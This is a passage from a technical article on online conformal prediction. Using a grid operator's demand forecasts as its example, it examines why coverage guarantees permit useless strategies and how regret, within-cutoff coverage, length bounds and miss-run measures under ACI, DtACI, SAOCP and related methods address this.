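In the block version, the grid operator plans for 1,000 days with α = 0.1 and publishes the whole-space set on the first 900 days and the empty set on the last 100. Only the empty sets miss, so there are exactly 100 misses regardless of demand. If (1 − α)T is not a whole number, rounding it down adds less than one miss, so the share of misses is within 1/T of the target. But the operator has to know T in advance, and the share of misses is still zero on day 900 and reaches the target only at the end.

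Spacing the empty sets evenly removes both defects. The operator issues the empty set on day t if ⌊αt⌋ is larger than ⌊α(t − 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the whole space otherwise. With α = 0.1, the empty sets fall on days 10, 20, 30 and so on. The number of misses up to day T is the sum of the differences ⌊αt⌋ − ⌊α(t − 1)⌋, which collapses to ⌊αT⌋. This is less than one away from αT, so

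|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| < 1/T

for every T and every data sequence. After 1,000 days the schedule is within 0.1 percentage points of its target, while the two-sided bound for ACI with γ = 0.005 allows 18.1. A user who chose a method by its coverage bound would choose the schedule.

Liu and colleagues describe the evenly spaced version as a minimal baseline for checking coverage metrics. They leave it out of their results tables, but some of its scores can be worked out with arithmetic. The table below adds those scores to the paper's results for forecasts of American Express's share price, with a 95% coverage target. UP-OCP is the paper's own method, based on an investment algorithm called the universal portfolio. KT is an earlier method based on betting, DtACI combines copies of ACI with different step sizes, and SF-OGD is a version of the threshold form whose steps shrink over time.

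| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Median length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-OCP | 93.2% | 4 | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| KT | 92.0% | 15 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| DtACI | 95.6% | 6 | 12.6 | infinite |
| SF-OGD, step size tuned in hindsight | 94.8% | 3 | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Evenly spaced schedule (calculated) | about 95% | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The schedule has the best coverage and the shortest run of misses, and only the interval lengths show that it is useless. Even the average length doesn't distinguish it from DtACI, because DtACI issues infinite intervals on at least a tenth of the days, although its typical interval is as short as its competitors'. Liu and colleagues conclude that coverage alone is a meaningless metric, and they plot it against average size.

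### Per-step validity has a useless strategy too

Useless strategies can satisfy per-step guarantees as well as long-run ones. The earlier random rule, which issues the whole space with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise, satisfies all four meanings of "90% coverage". Each day's draw is independent of everything else, so the probability of coverage is 90% for every input and every history, and therefore at each step. By the law of large numbers, the share of misses converges to 10% with probability one. After 1,000 days, it is typically within about one percentage point of that target.

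So neither promise ensures informative sets, but they differ in two ways.

Per-step validity rules out the fixed schedule, because the probability of coverage on day 10 is zero. A useless method can satisfy per-step validity only by randomising, so nobody can know in advance on which days it will output the empty set. This protection is modest, since the operator still sees the empty set before having to act on it.

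The larger difference is that per-step validity is compatible with informative sets on exchangeable data, as split conformal prediction shows, but not on arbitrary data. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, points out that if outcomes can be anything between 0 and 1, a method with 90% coverage at each step must issue sets whose average length is at least 90% of the range. If the next outcome is uniformly distributed and independent of the past, the probability that a set contains it equals the set's length, so the expected length must be at least 0.9. Since the method cannot know whether it faces this case, the requirement applies after every history. Long-run coverage avoids this requirement because it lets a method issue short sets and compensate later if they miss, but the same freedom also permits the schedule.

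Srinivas also notes that a random subset of the range, chosen without any data, reaches this minimum. Suppose demand always lies between 30 and 70 gigawatts. The operator picks a random starting point in this range and includes the next 36 gigawatts, continuing from 30 if the stretch passes 70. Every possible demand then has a 90% chance of being included. These sets are never empty and never cover the whole range, so counting extreme sets would not show that they are useless.

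### Pinball loss and regret

One way to exclude such strategies is to penalize them for the size of their mistakes. The usual penalty is the quantile loss from the threshold form of ACI, which most of this literature calls pinball loss. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for an interval that falls 1 gigawatt short of the outcome and 0.1 for one that extends 1 gigawatt past it. Regret is the method's accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed cutoff in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the method's average daily loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed cutoff or falls below it.

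Bhatnagar and colleagues test the block strategy on very simple data. All scores lie between 0 and D, and the strategy uses the cutoff D in place of the whole space and 0 in place of the empty set. (A cutoff of 0 still covers a forecast that is exactly right, so strictly the proof of coverage needs a cutoff just below 0.) Now let every score equal D/2. The best fixed cutoff is D/2, with no loss at all. The strategy loses αD/2 on each of the (1 − α)T steps with the cutoff D, and (1 − α)D/2 on each of the αT steps with the cutoff 0. Its regret is therefore

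(1 − α)T · αD/2 + αT · (1 − α)D/2 = α(1 − α)DT.

With α = 0.1, this is 90D after 1,000 steps. If the operator's errors cannot exceed 20 gigawatts and are exactly 10 gigawatts every day, the regret is 1,800. Half of it comes from intervals that are too wide and half from the empty ones.

The threshold form does far better on the same data. With η = 0.1 and a starting cutoff of 4.5, it misses on the first 62 days while the cutoff climbs to 10. After that the cutoff stays between 9.99 and 10.08. The regret after 1,000 days is about 158, nearly all of it from the climb. But the threshold form misses on about 155 days, or 15.5%, while the schedule misses on exactly 10%, so over this period the useless strategy has the better miss rate despite its higher regret.

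Some methods guarantee low regret on every sequence of bounded scores. Bhatnagar and colleagues show that SF-OGD's regret is at most (√3 + 1)D times the square root of the sum of (err_t − α)². With α = 0.1, this bound is at most 78D after 1,000 steps and 246D after 10,000, even if every step is a miss. The schedule's regret on the constant scores is higher, at 90D after 1,000 steps and 900D after 10,000.

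Pinball loss can also distinguish the schedule from a fixed cutoff with the same coverage and average size. Suppose the operator's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 5 gigawatts. The best fixed cutoff is 4.5, which misses 10% of the time. The schedule uses a cutoff of 5 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth, so its average cutoff is also 4.5 and its miss rate is also 10%. But the average pinball loss is 0.225 a day for the fixed cutoff and 0.45 for the schedule.

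Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about independent scores from a fixed distribution whose density is at least κ > 0 throughout a bounded range. If R_T is a bound on the expected regret, the expected squared distance between a method's average cutoff and the best cutoff is at most (2/κ)R_T/T. As the schedule above shows, a good average cutoff is weak evidence that a method is good. Without the averaging step, their proof gives a stronger result, because the same bound then applies to the average squared distance between the individual cutoffs and the best one. Low regret on stable data therefore means that the cutoff is close to the best one on most days.

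### Low regret and long-run coverage do not imply each other

The schedule shows that a method can have long-run coverage and high regret. A method can also have low regret without long-run coverage. In an example that Liu and colleagues adapt from earlier work, every score equals S and the method uses the cutoff S + 1/√t at step t. The cutoff is always slightly too high, so the regret is at most 2α√T, which is small compared with T. But the method never misses, so its miss rate stays at 0% instead of approaching α.

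Changing the sign makes the example more worrying. If the operator's error is exactly 4 gigawatts every day and the cutoff is 4 − 1/√t, every interval misses. Yet the regret after 1,000 days is only about 56, or 0.056 a day, and the daily average continues to fall towards zero. This is because pinball loss measures how far an interval falls short, and on day 1,000 the shortfall is only 0.03 gigawatts. The operator could absorb that without noticing, but a user who faces a fixed penalty for each miss would incur it every day.

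Is there a form of regret that does imply coverage? Liu and colleagues show that linearized regret does. It replaces each day's loss with the straight line that touches the loss curve at the chosen cutoff b_t. The slope g_t of this line is α after a covered step and −(1 − α) after a miss. Linearized regret against a fixed cutoff u is

Σ g_t(b_t − u) = Σ g_t b_t − u Σ g_t.

The sum of the slopes is αT minus the number of misses, so it measures how far the method is from its target. If the sum is far from zero, some large positive or negative u makes the regret large. A method that keeps linearized regret low against every u must therefore keep its miss rate near α, provided the scores do not grow too fast. With the cutoff 4 − 1/√t from the example, the line has slope −0.9 every day, so the regret against u = 5 grows by more than 0.9 a day and the method fails the test.

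The schedule also fails the linearized regret criterion, but for a different reason. Its miss rate is right, so the term with u nearly vanishes. If the cutoff is D on covered steps and 0 on misses, the remaining term, Σ g_t b_t, equals α(1 − α)DT. This holds for any scores above 0 and up to D, whereas ordinary regret is certain to be high only on some sequences. Of the criteria so far, only linearized regret excludes both the useless schedule and the method that always just misses.

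UP-OCP aims to keep regret low by treating the problem as an investment game with two imaginary stocks. One pays out after a miss and the other after a covered step, and the algorithm's wealth and the balance between the stocks determine the next cutoff. The operator does not have to choose a step size. For α = 0.1 and errors of at most 20 gigawatts, the paper's theorem guarantees a miss rate within about 6.4 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps. This guarantee is much looser than the schedule's 0.1 points, but it comes with a limit on regret.

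### Coverage within groups and within cutoffs

Another approach still counts misses but requires the right miss rate within subsets of the steps as well as overall. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, multivalid conformal prediction, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2022. It picks its cutoff from a grid and guarantees coverage separately for the steps at which it used each cutoff. Multivalid guarantees can also hold separately for groups of cases, such as weekdays or types of customer.

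Group coverage alone does little to rule out the useless strategies. Over 70 days, the evenly spaced schedule issues seven empty sets, one on each day of the week. Each day of the week occurs ten times, so each has a miss rate of exactly 10%. The schedule fails only if a group coincides with it, for example if the operator does maintenance every tenth day. The random version passes for any group that occurs often enough, because its draws are independent of group membership.

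Requiring coverage within each cutoff is much more effective, because the schedule's two kinds of set have miss rates of 0% and 100%, and neither is near 10%. Randomising the schedule does not help it meet this requirement, because the whole-space sets still never miss.

On stable data, the requirement nearly determines the method. If scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the miss rate among steps with a given cutoff approaches the probability that a score exceeds that cutoff. A cutoff that the method keeps using can therefore have a 10% miss rate only if it is the 90% quantile of the scores. This result depends on the sets being nested around a forecast, with the cutoff determining the set. The random 36-gigawatt sets all have the same size and miss 10% of the time, so a check that grouped sets by size instead of by cutoff would accept them.

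Probability forecasts for weather can have the same problem. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster follows a fixed schedule, unrelated to the weather, that gives a 100% chance of rain on three days out of every ten and a 0% chance on the others. The average forecast matches how often it rains, but it rains on only 30% of the days with a 100% forecast. A calibrated forecaster has to match the frequency for each announced probability separately, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Coverage within each cutoff applies the same requirement to prediction sets.

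Calibration doesn't require a forecaster to use all the available information. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated, even if a glance at the sky would have improved the forecast. Similarly, an operator who always uses the 90% quantile of all errors has correct coverage for that one cutoff, even if calm days need only half the margin. To require something better, the operator would have to specify calm and volatile days as groups and require correct coverage for each combination of group and cutoff.

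Predictability is a further obstacle in both settings. An opponent who can predict a deterministic forecaster's announcements can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so no announced probability matches how often it rains. Against a deterministic conformal method, the opponent can place the score just above the cutoff whenever the set leaves room for a miss, so each cutoff has a miss rate of either 100% or 0%. To guarantee coverage within every cutoff against such an opponent, a method has to choose its cutoff partly at random and hide the draw until the opponent has committed to an outcome. ACI is deterministic, but its weaker guarantee about the overall share of misses still holds.

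Swap regret expresses much the same requirement in terms of loss. Ordinary regret compares a method with one fixed cutoff for the whole run. Swap regret groups the steps by the cutoff the method used, finds the best replacement cutoff for each group, and adds up the reductions in loss. Suppose the operator used a cutoff of 4.5 gigawatts on 400 days. The cutoff with the lowest pinball loss on those days is the 90% quantile of their errors. If 4.5 is already that quantile, no replacement would reduce the loss, and about 40 of the 400 days were misses. If 100 of them were misses, a higher cutoff would have reduced the loss.

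When errors are spread out and the method uses a limited number of cutoffs, low swap regret and coverage within each cutoff go together. This no longer holds when many errors are equal. If every error is exactly 4 gigawatts and the cutoff is always 4, swap regret is zero but there are no misses. It also doesn't hold if the method never repeats a cutoff, as with 4 − 1/√t, because a miss rate based on a single day is always 0% or 100%. The schedule also fails under swap regret, which is at least as large as ordinary regret because one allowed swap is to replace every cutoff with the same value. On the constant errors of 10 gigawatts, both regrets are 1,800.

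### Guarantees on the size of the sets

Pinball loss penalises width only indirectly, but Srinivas limits the length of the intervals directly. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the number of days T is known, and the benchmark is the shortest fixed interval that, in hindsight, covers a share 1 − α of the outcomes. The aim is to make few misses with intervals at most μ times as long as the benchmark. The schedule's intervals have an average length of 0.9, so if the benchmark has length 0.01, they are on average 90 times as long.

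On exchangeable data, intervals can be short and still have correct coverage. With probability at least 99%, no interval from Srinivas's algorithm is longer than the larger of the benchmark and a chosen minimum width. The algorithm's expected coverage falls short of 1 − α by order √(log T/T), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

On arbitrary data, they conflict. For any μ above 3, Srinivas's algorithm keeps every interval within μ times the benchmark or the minimum width w, whichever is larger. But its number of misses can reach the order of

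(log(1/w)/log μ)(αT + 1).

If w is a thousandth of the range and μ is 5, the first factor is about 4.3. A user with a 1% target over 1,000 days would accept 10 misses. The bound is about 47 times a constant that the stated result does not specify. Allowing intervals up to 32 times the benchmark would reduce the factor from 4.3 to about 2.

Srinivas proves that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable, even for methods that randomise or use sets other than intervals. Intuitively, an opponent who chooses the data can widen its range in stages. Suppose the outcomes have stayed within a tiny interval and then start to fall far outside it. As long as fewer than αT of them fall outside, the tiny interval remains the benchmark, because the benchmark may miss a share α of the outcomes. A method that must stay close to the benchmark cannot safely widen its sets yet, so it misses most of these outcomes.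 Once the benchmark has grown, the opponent does the same at a larger scale. The factor log(1/w)/log μ is roughly the number of scales.

The algorithm keeps its current interval until that interval would have missed more than αT of all past outcomes. It then finds the shortest interval that would have missed no more than αT of them and stretches it by the factor μ. The interval starts as the single point 0, so with α = 0.1 and T = 1,000, it could miss about 100 times before it first changes, even if every outcome were the same.

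A guarantee on length therefore removes the useless schedule but gives up the exact long-run target. Srinivas shows that this happens even on easy data. If the target α is below 25% and a method keeps its average length within a factor μ of the benchmark on every sequence, then on some stream of independent draws its misses exceed αT by a factor of the order of log(1/w)/log μ or log(1/α), whichever is smaller. With a 1% target, w = 0.001 and μ = 5, these quantities are 4.3 and 4.6. An operator who expects stable data but also wants short intervals in the worst case may have to accept several times as many misses as the target allows.

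## Runs of consecutive misses

The long-run guarantee hardly restricts how many misses can occur in a row. ACI's updates eventually end any run of misses, but the longest possible run grows while the intervals are covering well.

### The longest run under ACI

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, and misses remain possible until the level falls below 0. From a start at 0.1, 22 misses bring the level down to 0.001, so a 23rd is still possible. It takes the level to −0.0035, and the next set cannot miss. In general, the longest run that can start from a working level a is

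⌊a/(γ(1 − α))⌋ + 1.

Covered steps raise the level, which lengthens the possible run of misses. After 1,000 covered steps in a row, the level is 0.6 and the formula gives a possible run of 134 misses. Every nine covered steps allow one more later miss.

Suppose the operator keeps the original 99 errors, spread evenly between 0 and 5 gigawatts, and a better weather service holds every new error below 2 gigawatts for 1,000 days. By then the cutoff has fallen from 4.5 to 2 gigawatts. If a new tariff then pushes every error above 5 gigawatts, all finite intervals miss, and the operator gets 134 misses in a row, which is more than four months. The miss rate over all 1,134 days is still 11.8%, within the cap derived earlier.

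The level cannot rise much above 1, so the longest possible run is 223 misses, and a run that long is possible only after about 1,800 covered steps. On stable data, the level stays much closer to its target, with a standard deviation of about 0.015 at this step size. It is usually between 0.07 and 0.13, which allows runs of 16 to 29 misses if a shift occurs.

Adding new errors to the pool usually shortens a run, since large errors raise the cutoff directly, but it doesn't improve the worst case, because each error could still exceed all earlier ones.

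The operator could also remove the allowance by keeping the working level at or below α. No run could then exceed 23 misses, and the cap on total misses would still hold, but the miss rate would no longer converge to exactly 10%. On stable data the level would fluctuate below 0.1 and average about 0.088, so the intervals would miss roughly 9% of the time and be slightly wider.

### Misses within a window

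The sum behind the long-run guarantee also works for any window of k steps. If the window starts at step s, the number of misses in it exceeds αk by exactly (α_s − α_{s+k})/γ. The working level always stays between −γ(1 − α) and 1 + γα, a range of length 1 + γ. The share of misses in the window is therefore within

(1 + γ)/(γk)

of the target. For γ = 0.005 this is 201/k. With k = 100, the bound is 201 percentage points, which rules out nothing. With k = 1,000 it is 20.1 points, so up to 30.1% of the steps may be misses. A window has to be at least 224 steps long before the bound guarantees even one covered step.

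An operator who knows the current working level, α_s, can set a tighter limit on misses. The next k steps can contain at most αk + α_s/γ + (1 − α) misses. Over the next 100 days, that means at most 30 misses if the level is now 0.1, but the formula gives no useful limit if the level is 0.6.

### Jumps in the scores

In the threshold form, each miss raises the cutoff by η(1 − α). If scores near the cutoff suddenly jump by Δ and stay there, the cutoff catches up after about Δ/(η(1 − α)) consecutive misses. With η = 0.1 gigawatts, a jump of 5.5 gigawatts causes 62 misses and a jump of 11 gigawatts causes 123. Under ACI, the limit of 23 misses from a level of 0.1 doesn't depend on the size of the jump.

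In the threshold form, calm periods also allow longer runs of misses later. Suppose the operator's errors stay at 1 gigawatt for 350 days, during which the cutoff drifts down from 4.5 to 1. If errors of 4.5 gigawatts then return, the next 39 intervals miss, although the original cutoff would have covered all 39 days.

Letting the interval widen faster as the correction grows can shorten a run of misses. In *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) update a parameter θ by fixed steps, but one version of their method widens the interval by e^θ − 1 when θ is positive. If the operator used a step size of 0.1, measured the widening in gigawatts and started from θ = 0, a jump of 5.5 gigawatts would cause 21 misses instead of 62. The long-run guarantee still holds because it depends only on θ.

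### The cost of a larger step size

A larger step size shortens the longest run but makes the working level less stable. The table uses α = 0.1 and the approximate variance given earlier for stable data.

| Step size γ | Longest run from level 0.1 | Longest run from level 1 | Standard deviation of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 223 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 112 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 23 | 0.047 |
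| 0.1 | 2 | 12 | 0.067 |

For errors spread evenly between 0 and 5 gigawatts, raising the step size γ from 0.005 to 0.05 increases the typical fluctuation in the cutoff from about 0.07 to 0.24 gigawatts. It also produces more infinite intervals. The allowance builds up at the same rate whatever the step size, but a larger step size lowers the maximum it can reach.

No method can avoid this trade-off entirely on arbitrary data. Suppose a method guarantees at most three misses in a row. After three misses, its next set must contain every outcome, because any outcome it left out could occur. Any method that limits runs of misses on every sequence must therefore output the whole outcome space whenever a run of misses reaches that limit.

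Feldman and colleagues tested several step sizes on simulated data whose distribution changed about every 500 steps. Larger steps gave shorter runs of misses and wider intervals. They suggest choosing the step size with the lowest pinball loss on validation data. This seems sensible if the validation period contains shifts like those expected later, but one with few shifts would tend to favour a small step size and therefore long runs.

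### Measuring how misses cluster

The simplest measure is the average length of a streak of misses, which is the number of misses divided by the number of separate streaks. Feldman and colleagues illustrate it with two methods that each cover 12 of 15 steps. One misses twice in a row and once elsewhere, for an average of 1.5, while the other misses three times in a row, for an average of 3.

If misses are independent and have probability α, the expected streak length is 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α), or about 1.11 for a 10% target. An average of 1 is not ideal, because it means a covered step follows every miss, so misses are less clustered than they would be by chance. This often indicates that the sets become too wide after each miss. In the step-size experiment, the largest step size produced an average of exactly 1 and overly wide intervals. The useless schedule with an empty set on every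 tenth day also has an average of 1.

The average streak length can be ideal even when one run of misses is very long. Suppose 10,000 days contain one run of 100 misses and 900 isolated misses. The average is then 1,000/901, or about 1.11, which is the ideal value.

A second measure from the same paper would detect this run. It counts consecutive misses up to the current step and resets to zero when a step is covered. If misses are independent, its average is α/(1 − α), which is 1/9 for α = 0.1. A run of length L adds L(L + 1)/2 to the sum of the counts, so a run's contribution grows faster than its length. In the example with 10,000 days, the average count is about 0.6, more than five times the value for independent misses.

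Feldman and colleagues measured this count on five real series, covering electricity use, household energy, road traffic, wind power and electricity prices. Intervals with 90% long-run coverage had an average count above 1/9, so their misses were clustered. They then replaced the miss indicator in the update with the count, using a target of 1/9. Since the count is never smaller than the miss indicator, this also keeps the long-run miss rate at or below 1/9.

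If the operator applied this change to the working level with γ = 0.005, the longest possible run of misses would be 6 instead of 23 from the start, and 16 instead of 134 after 1,000 covered steps. But the 28 intervals after that run of 16 would be infinite.

In their regression experiments, Feldman and colleagues had the prediction set become the whole space only when θ reached 9,999. With the ordinary miss indicator and the largest step size they tried, 0.35, a run of misses could therefore last more than 31,000 steps if outcomes were unbounded. The series had only 20,000 steps, so the good coverage they measured must have come from the behaviour of the data and the forecasting model, not from the worst-case guarantee.

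Many papers instead plot rolling coverage, the share of covered steps in a moving window. A run of 23 misses lowers coverage from its normal level by about 4 percentage points in a 500-day window and by 69 points in a 30-day window. But short windows also vary more by chance. If misses are independent, the standard deviation of rolling coverage is 1.3 points for 500 days and 5.5 points for 30 days.

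Bhatnagar and colleagues report the largest gap between the miss rate and its target over all windows of 20 steps. Over their test periods of 120 steps, even a perfect method with independent misses would have an average largest gap of about 13.5 points, so this is a better benchmark than zero. On 414 hourly series with forecasts from boosted decision trees, the largest gap averaged 25.2 points for split conformal prediction and 14.3 for their own method, SAOCP. The SAOCP figure is close to what chance alone would produce. On 4,227 daily series, the averages were 46.6 and 21.3 points, respectively. In the daily experiment, they issued forecasts for 30 days at a time, so the intervals could react to a shift only after each batch.

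### Guarantees for every window

DtACI and SAOCP are both designed to perform well over shorter periods as well as in the long run. DtACI, introduced in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2024), runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and averages their working levels. The weights depend on each copy's pinball loss, with recent steps counting most, so the copies with large step sizes can dominate the average soon after a sudden change. AgACI gives old and recent performance similar weight. In a simulation where the shifts suddenly became much larger and later shrank again, AgACI was slow to adjust its step size each time.

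The theorem for DtACI limits how far its average pinball loss can exceed that of the best working levels in hindsight, over every window of one preset length, for which Gibbs and Candès use 500 steps. The best levels may change over time, and the bound is looser the more they move. The loss is measured on the scale of the working level, so a miss at a level of 0.1 adds a loss of at most 0.09. Even if the best level never moves, the bound allows an average excess loss of more than 0.2 per step, so it does not rule out 500 misses in a row. The algorithm would normally react much sooner, because the level of its fastest copy drops below 0 after one miss at 0.1.

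Gibbs and Candès need further assumptions about the scores, including that coverage changes smoothly with the working level, to turn the bound on loss into one on coverage. DtACI also gives up some of ACI's long-run guarantee. Its miss rate is guaranteed to converge to α only if two tuning parameters shrink to zero, and Gibbs and Candès advise against this in most cases because it makes the method rely more on old data. With constant parameters, they found a small bias that had little practical effect.

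SAOCP provides a bound for windows of all lengths at once. At every step it starts a new copy of a simpler updating method, and each copy has a limited lifetime. Most copies are short-lived and a few last much longer. SAOCP averages the cutoffs of the active copies according to their performance, so copies that started after a shift can take over from those that remember the old data. If scores lie between 0 and D, its regret over any window of k steps is at most

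15D√(k(log T + 1)).

The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks as windows get longer, at close to the best possible rate, but its constant is large. When α = 0.1, the loss on a single step can never exceed 0.9D, and in a run of 10,000 steps the bound falls below that maximum only for windows longer than about 2,800 steps.

Even a much tighter bound on regret would allow runs of narrow misses, as in the earlier example of a cutoff that was always slightly too low. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove approximate coverage on every window, but only under regularity conditions on the distribution of the scores. If that distribution is stable within a window of length k, the coverage error shrinks at best like k^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error requires a window 16 times as long.

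### Local coverage after a shift

ACI, DtACI and SAOCP all change how the method reacts to misses. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, instead change the past errors that determine the cutoff. Normally, each of these errors comes from the model as it was on the day of the forecast, so errors from just after a shift, when the model was still wrong, keep later intervals wide. Retrospective adjustment refits the model after each new outcome and recomputes all recent errors as if the new model had made those forecasts, leaving each day out of the fit when predicting it.

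Doing this directly would require hundreds of refits per step. Jun and Ohn restrict the method to models such as kernel ridge regression, for which a short formula gives all the recomputed errors from one fit. The working level still follows the ACI update, so the long-run guarantee carries over, and so does the worst-case run of 23 misses. (The paper assigns the empty set to levels below 0 and the whole space to levels above 1. This is the wrong way round for the proof and presumably a slip.)

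Each simulation ran for 1,000 steps, with an abrupt change at step 251, and was repeated 50 times. The target coverage was 90%. The results below are for ACI with kernel ridge regression.

| Simulated relation | Past errors | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | kept as first computed | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| Linear | recomputed | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| Nonlinear | kept as first computed | 93.7% | 2.63 |
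| Nonlinear | recomputed | 90.3% | 2.13 |

In the linear case, recomputing the errors made the intervals 30% narrower. Replacing ACI with DtACI, SAOCP or two other update rules made less difference. The average width across the five rules ranged from 3.76 to 4.16 without recomputation and from 2.72 to 3.04 with it. At least for this kind of shift, outdated errors in the pool affected the width more than the choice of update rule did.

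These averages do not measure runs, since many misses just after step 251 could be followed by a long period of excessive coverage. Jun and Ohn therefore also plot rolling coverage over 250 steps. With retrospective adjustment, this coverage stayed close to 90% after the shift, while the other methods adapted poorly. On real data, including the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 financial crisis, the other methods' coverage dropped sharply and recovered gradually. However, a run of 23 misses would lower a 250-step average by only about 8 points, so a steady curve does not rule out shorter runs.

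Li, Koa and Huang (2026), in *SPACE*, measured coverage over much shorter windows of 30 steps. Their method forecasts several quantities at once and produces a joint region for them. It takes the region's shape from the forecasting model's simulated outcomes. To set the size, it searches backwards for the longest recent period whose scores still resemble the latest ones and applies ACI to the scores from that period.

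The method was tested on seven datasets with eight forecasting models and a 90% target. Depending on the dataset, rolling coverage differed from the target by 3.2 to 5.5 percentage points on average, and between 0.6% and 6.6% of windows were more than 10 points off. Independent misses at a rate of exactly 10% would give an average gap of 4.2 points, with 2.6% of windows more than 10 points off. On most datasets, the method's results were therefore close to what independent misses would produce.

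On electricity data, 36% of windows were more than 10 points off for the strongest competing method, which bases the shape of its regions on past errors, compared with 2.1% for SPACE. On one set of transformer measurements, that method did slightly better than SPACE, with 4.7% against 6.5%. Li and colleagues compared SPACE only with other methods for joint regions, so the results do not show how much it would improve on plain ACI for a single series. They also expect SPACE to have difficulty when changes are gradual, because recent scores then give no clear signal, and when changes are frequent, because there is too little data from the current regime.

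## Why a correct average says little about the next prediction

Suppose the grid operator's forecast errors are spread evenly in size between 0 and 5 gigawatts for 1,000 days. For the first 500 days, the interval extends 5 gigawatts either side of the forecast and covers every outcome. For the other 500, it extends only 4 gigawatts and covers 80% of outcomes on average. Average coverage is 90%, but the chance of coverage was not 90% on any day. Someone who schedules reserve on day 800 for a 10% risk of a miss faces a 20% risk. Checking for runs of misses would probably not reveal the problem, because independent misses at a rate of 20% rarely come more than four in a row over 500 days.

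Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note in *conformalForecast* that it also does not ensure coverage for a whole path of forecasts at once. They applied conformal methods to electricity price forecasts for five Australian regions, 15 to 60 minutes ahead. Overall coverage was generally close to the target, but coverage over rolling windows varied with the method and forecast horizon.

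Per-step validity would not solve the operator's problem. If a coin toss before day 1 decided which half came first, every day would have 90% coverage averaged over the toss, but the chance of a miss on any given day would still be either 0% or 20%. To plan for tomorrow, the operator needs coverage given the past.

### Realised misses and true miss rates

Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, distinguishes the realised miss err_t from the true miss rate ν_t. The operator learns err_t, which records whether the set missed, when the outcome arrives. The true miss rate is the probability that the set misses, given everything known when the operator issues the set, and nobody observes this probability. An interval with a true miss rate of 20% usually covers the outcome, so one covered day is weak evidence about that rate.

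Over many days, the realised share of misses stays close to the average of the true miss rates. Given the past, a miss on day t has probability ν_t, so err_t − ν_t has an expected value of zero, however the data shift. If the true miss rate is about 10% each day, the two averages typically differ by roughly one percentage point after 1,000 days. A realised share of 10% is therefore good evidence that the true rates averaged about 10% over the same period.

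A correct average miss rate is not evidence about the miss rate on any particular day. The average is 10% if the true rate is 10% every day, if it is 0% on half the days and 20% on the other half, or if it is 0% on nine days out of ten and 100% on the tenth. More data would bring the observed share of misses closer to the average of the true rates, but would not bring the daily rates closer together.

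Missing outcomes add to the uncertainty. Suppose the operator learns the outcome on a random 80% of days and finds misses on 10% of those. The overall miss rate could be anything from 8%, if none of the other days was a miss, to 28%, if all of them were. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that the observed data cannot narrow such a range when the prediction set is neither empty nor the whole line, because misses on rounds with unrevealed outcomes do not affect the data.

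### Any bounded set can fail on the next step

Fang proves that, if the data can shift in any way, no method with bounded sets can keep every true miss rate below α. On any day t*, the interval has finite endpoints, so some number K is large enough that the interval lies between −K and K with probability at least 1 − ε. Now suppose a second world is identical until the operator issues that interval, but the day's demand then comes from a normal distribution centred far beyond K.

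The method computes the interval from the history and the current input. Both are the same in the two worlds, so the interval is the same too. In the second world, with probability at least 1 − ε, the interval has a true miss rate of at least 1 − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the interval is almost certain to miss. The proof compares worlds with the same history, much like the earlier proof about coverage for every input.

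An operator could reasonably exclude demand of a million gigawatts because it is physically impossible. That is an assumption about the shift, though, and weak assumptions don't help much. If the operator knows only that demand lies between 30 and 70 gigawatts, the argument still applies to any interval that omits part of this range, because a shift could concentrate demand in the omitted part. The only exceptions are sets drawn at random, like the uninformative 36-gigawatt ones.

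Control at every step is possible under stronger assumptions. Fang cites methods that achieve it with high probability when observations are drawn independently from one distribution, or when the distribution shifts and the user knows how much more or less likely each observation has become. Users rarely know this, and errors in estimating it invalidate the guarantee.

### Keeping the true average below its target

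A single failure raises the average of the true miss rates over t days by at most 1/t, so the average can stay at or below α if it was low enough beforehand. Fang therefore aims to keep this running average at or below α at all times simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee also covers a time the operator chooses after looking at the data.

ACI alone does not achieve this. Its realised misses can exceed the allowance αt by up to (α + γ)/γ, which is 21 for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, as derived earlier. The true rates may also add up to more than the realised misses if the operator was lucky.

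To allow for luck, Fang adds a margin m_t to the count of misses. The margin comes from a confidence sequence, a set of confidence limits that hold simultaneously at all times. Ordinary 95% limits are valid only at one preset time, and an operator who checked them every morning would have a much higher chance of finding them wrong at some point. With the margin, the certified sum

U_t = err_1 + … + err_t + m_t

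is at least as large as the sum of the true miss rates at every t, with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires no assumption about the data beyond learning each outcome.

The method then runs ACI on the certified sum and subtracts a buffer B:

α_{t+1} = α + γ(αt − U_t − B).

Without the margin and the buffer, this is the ordinary ACI update in summed form. The buffer must be at least α/γ − α + c, where c is the most the certified sum can rise in one step.

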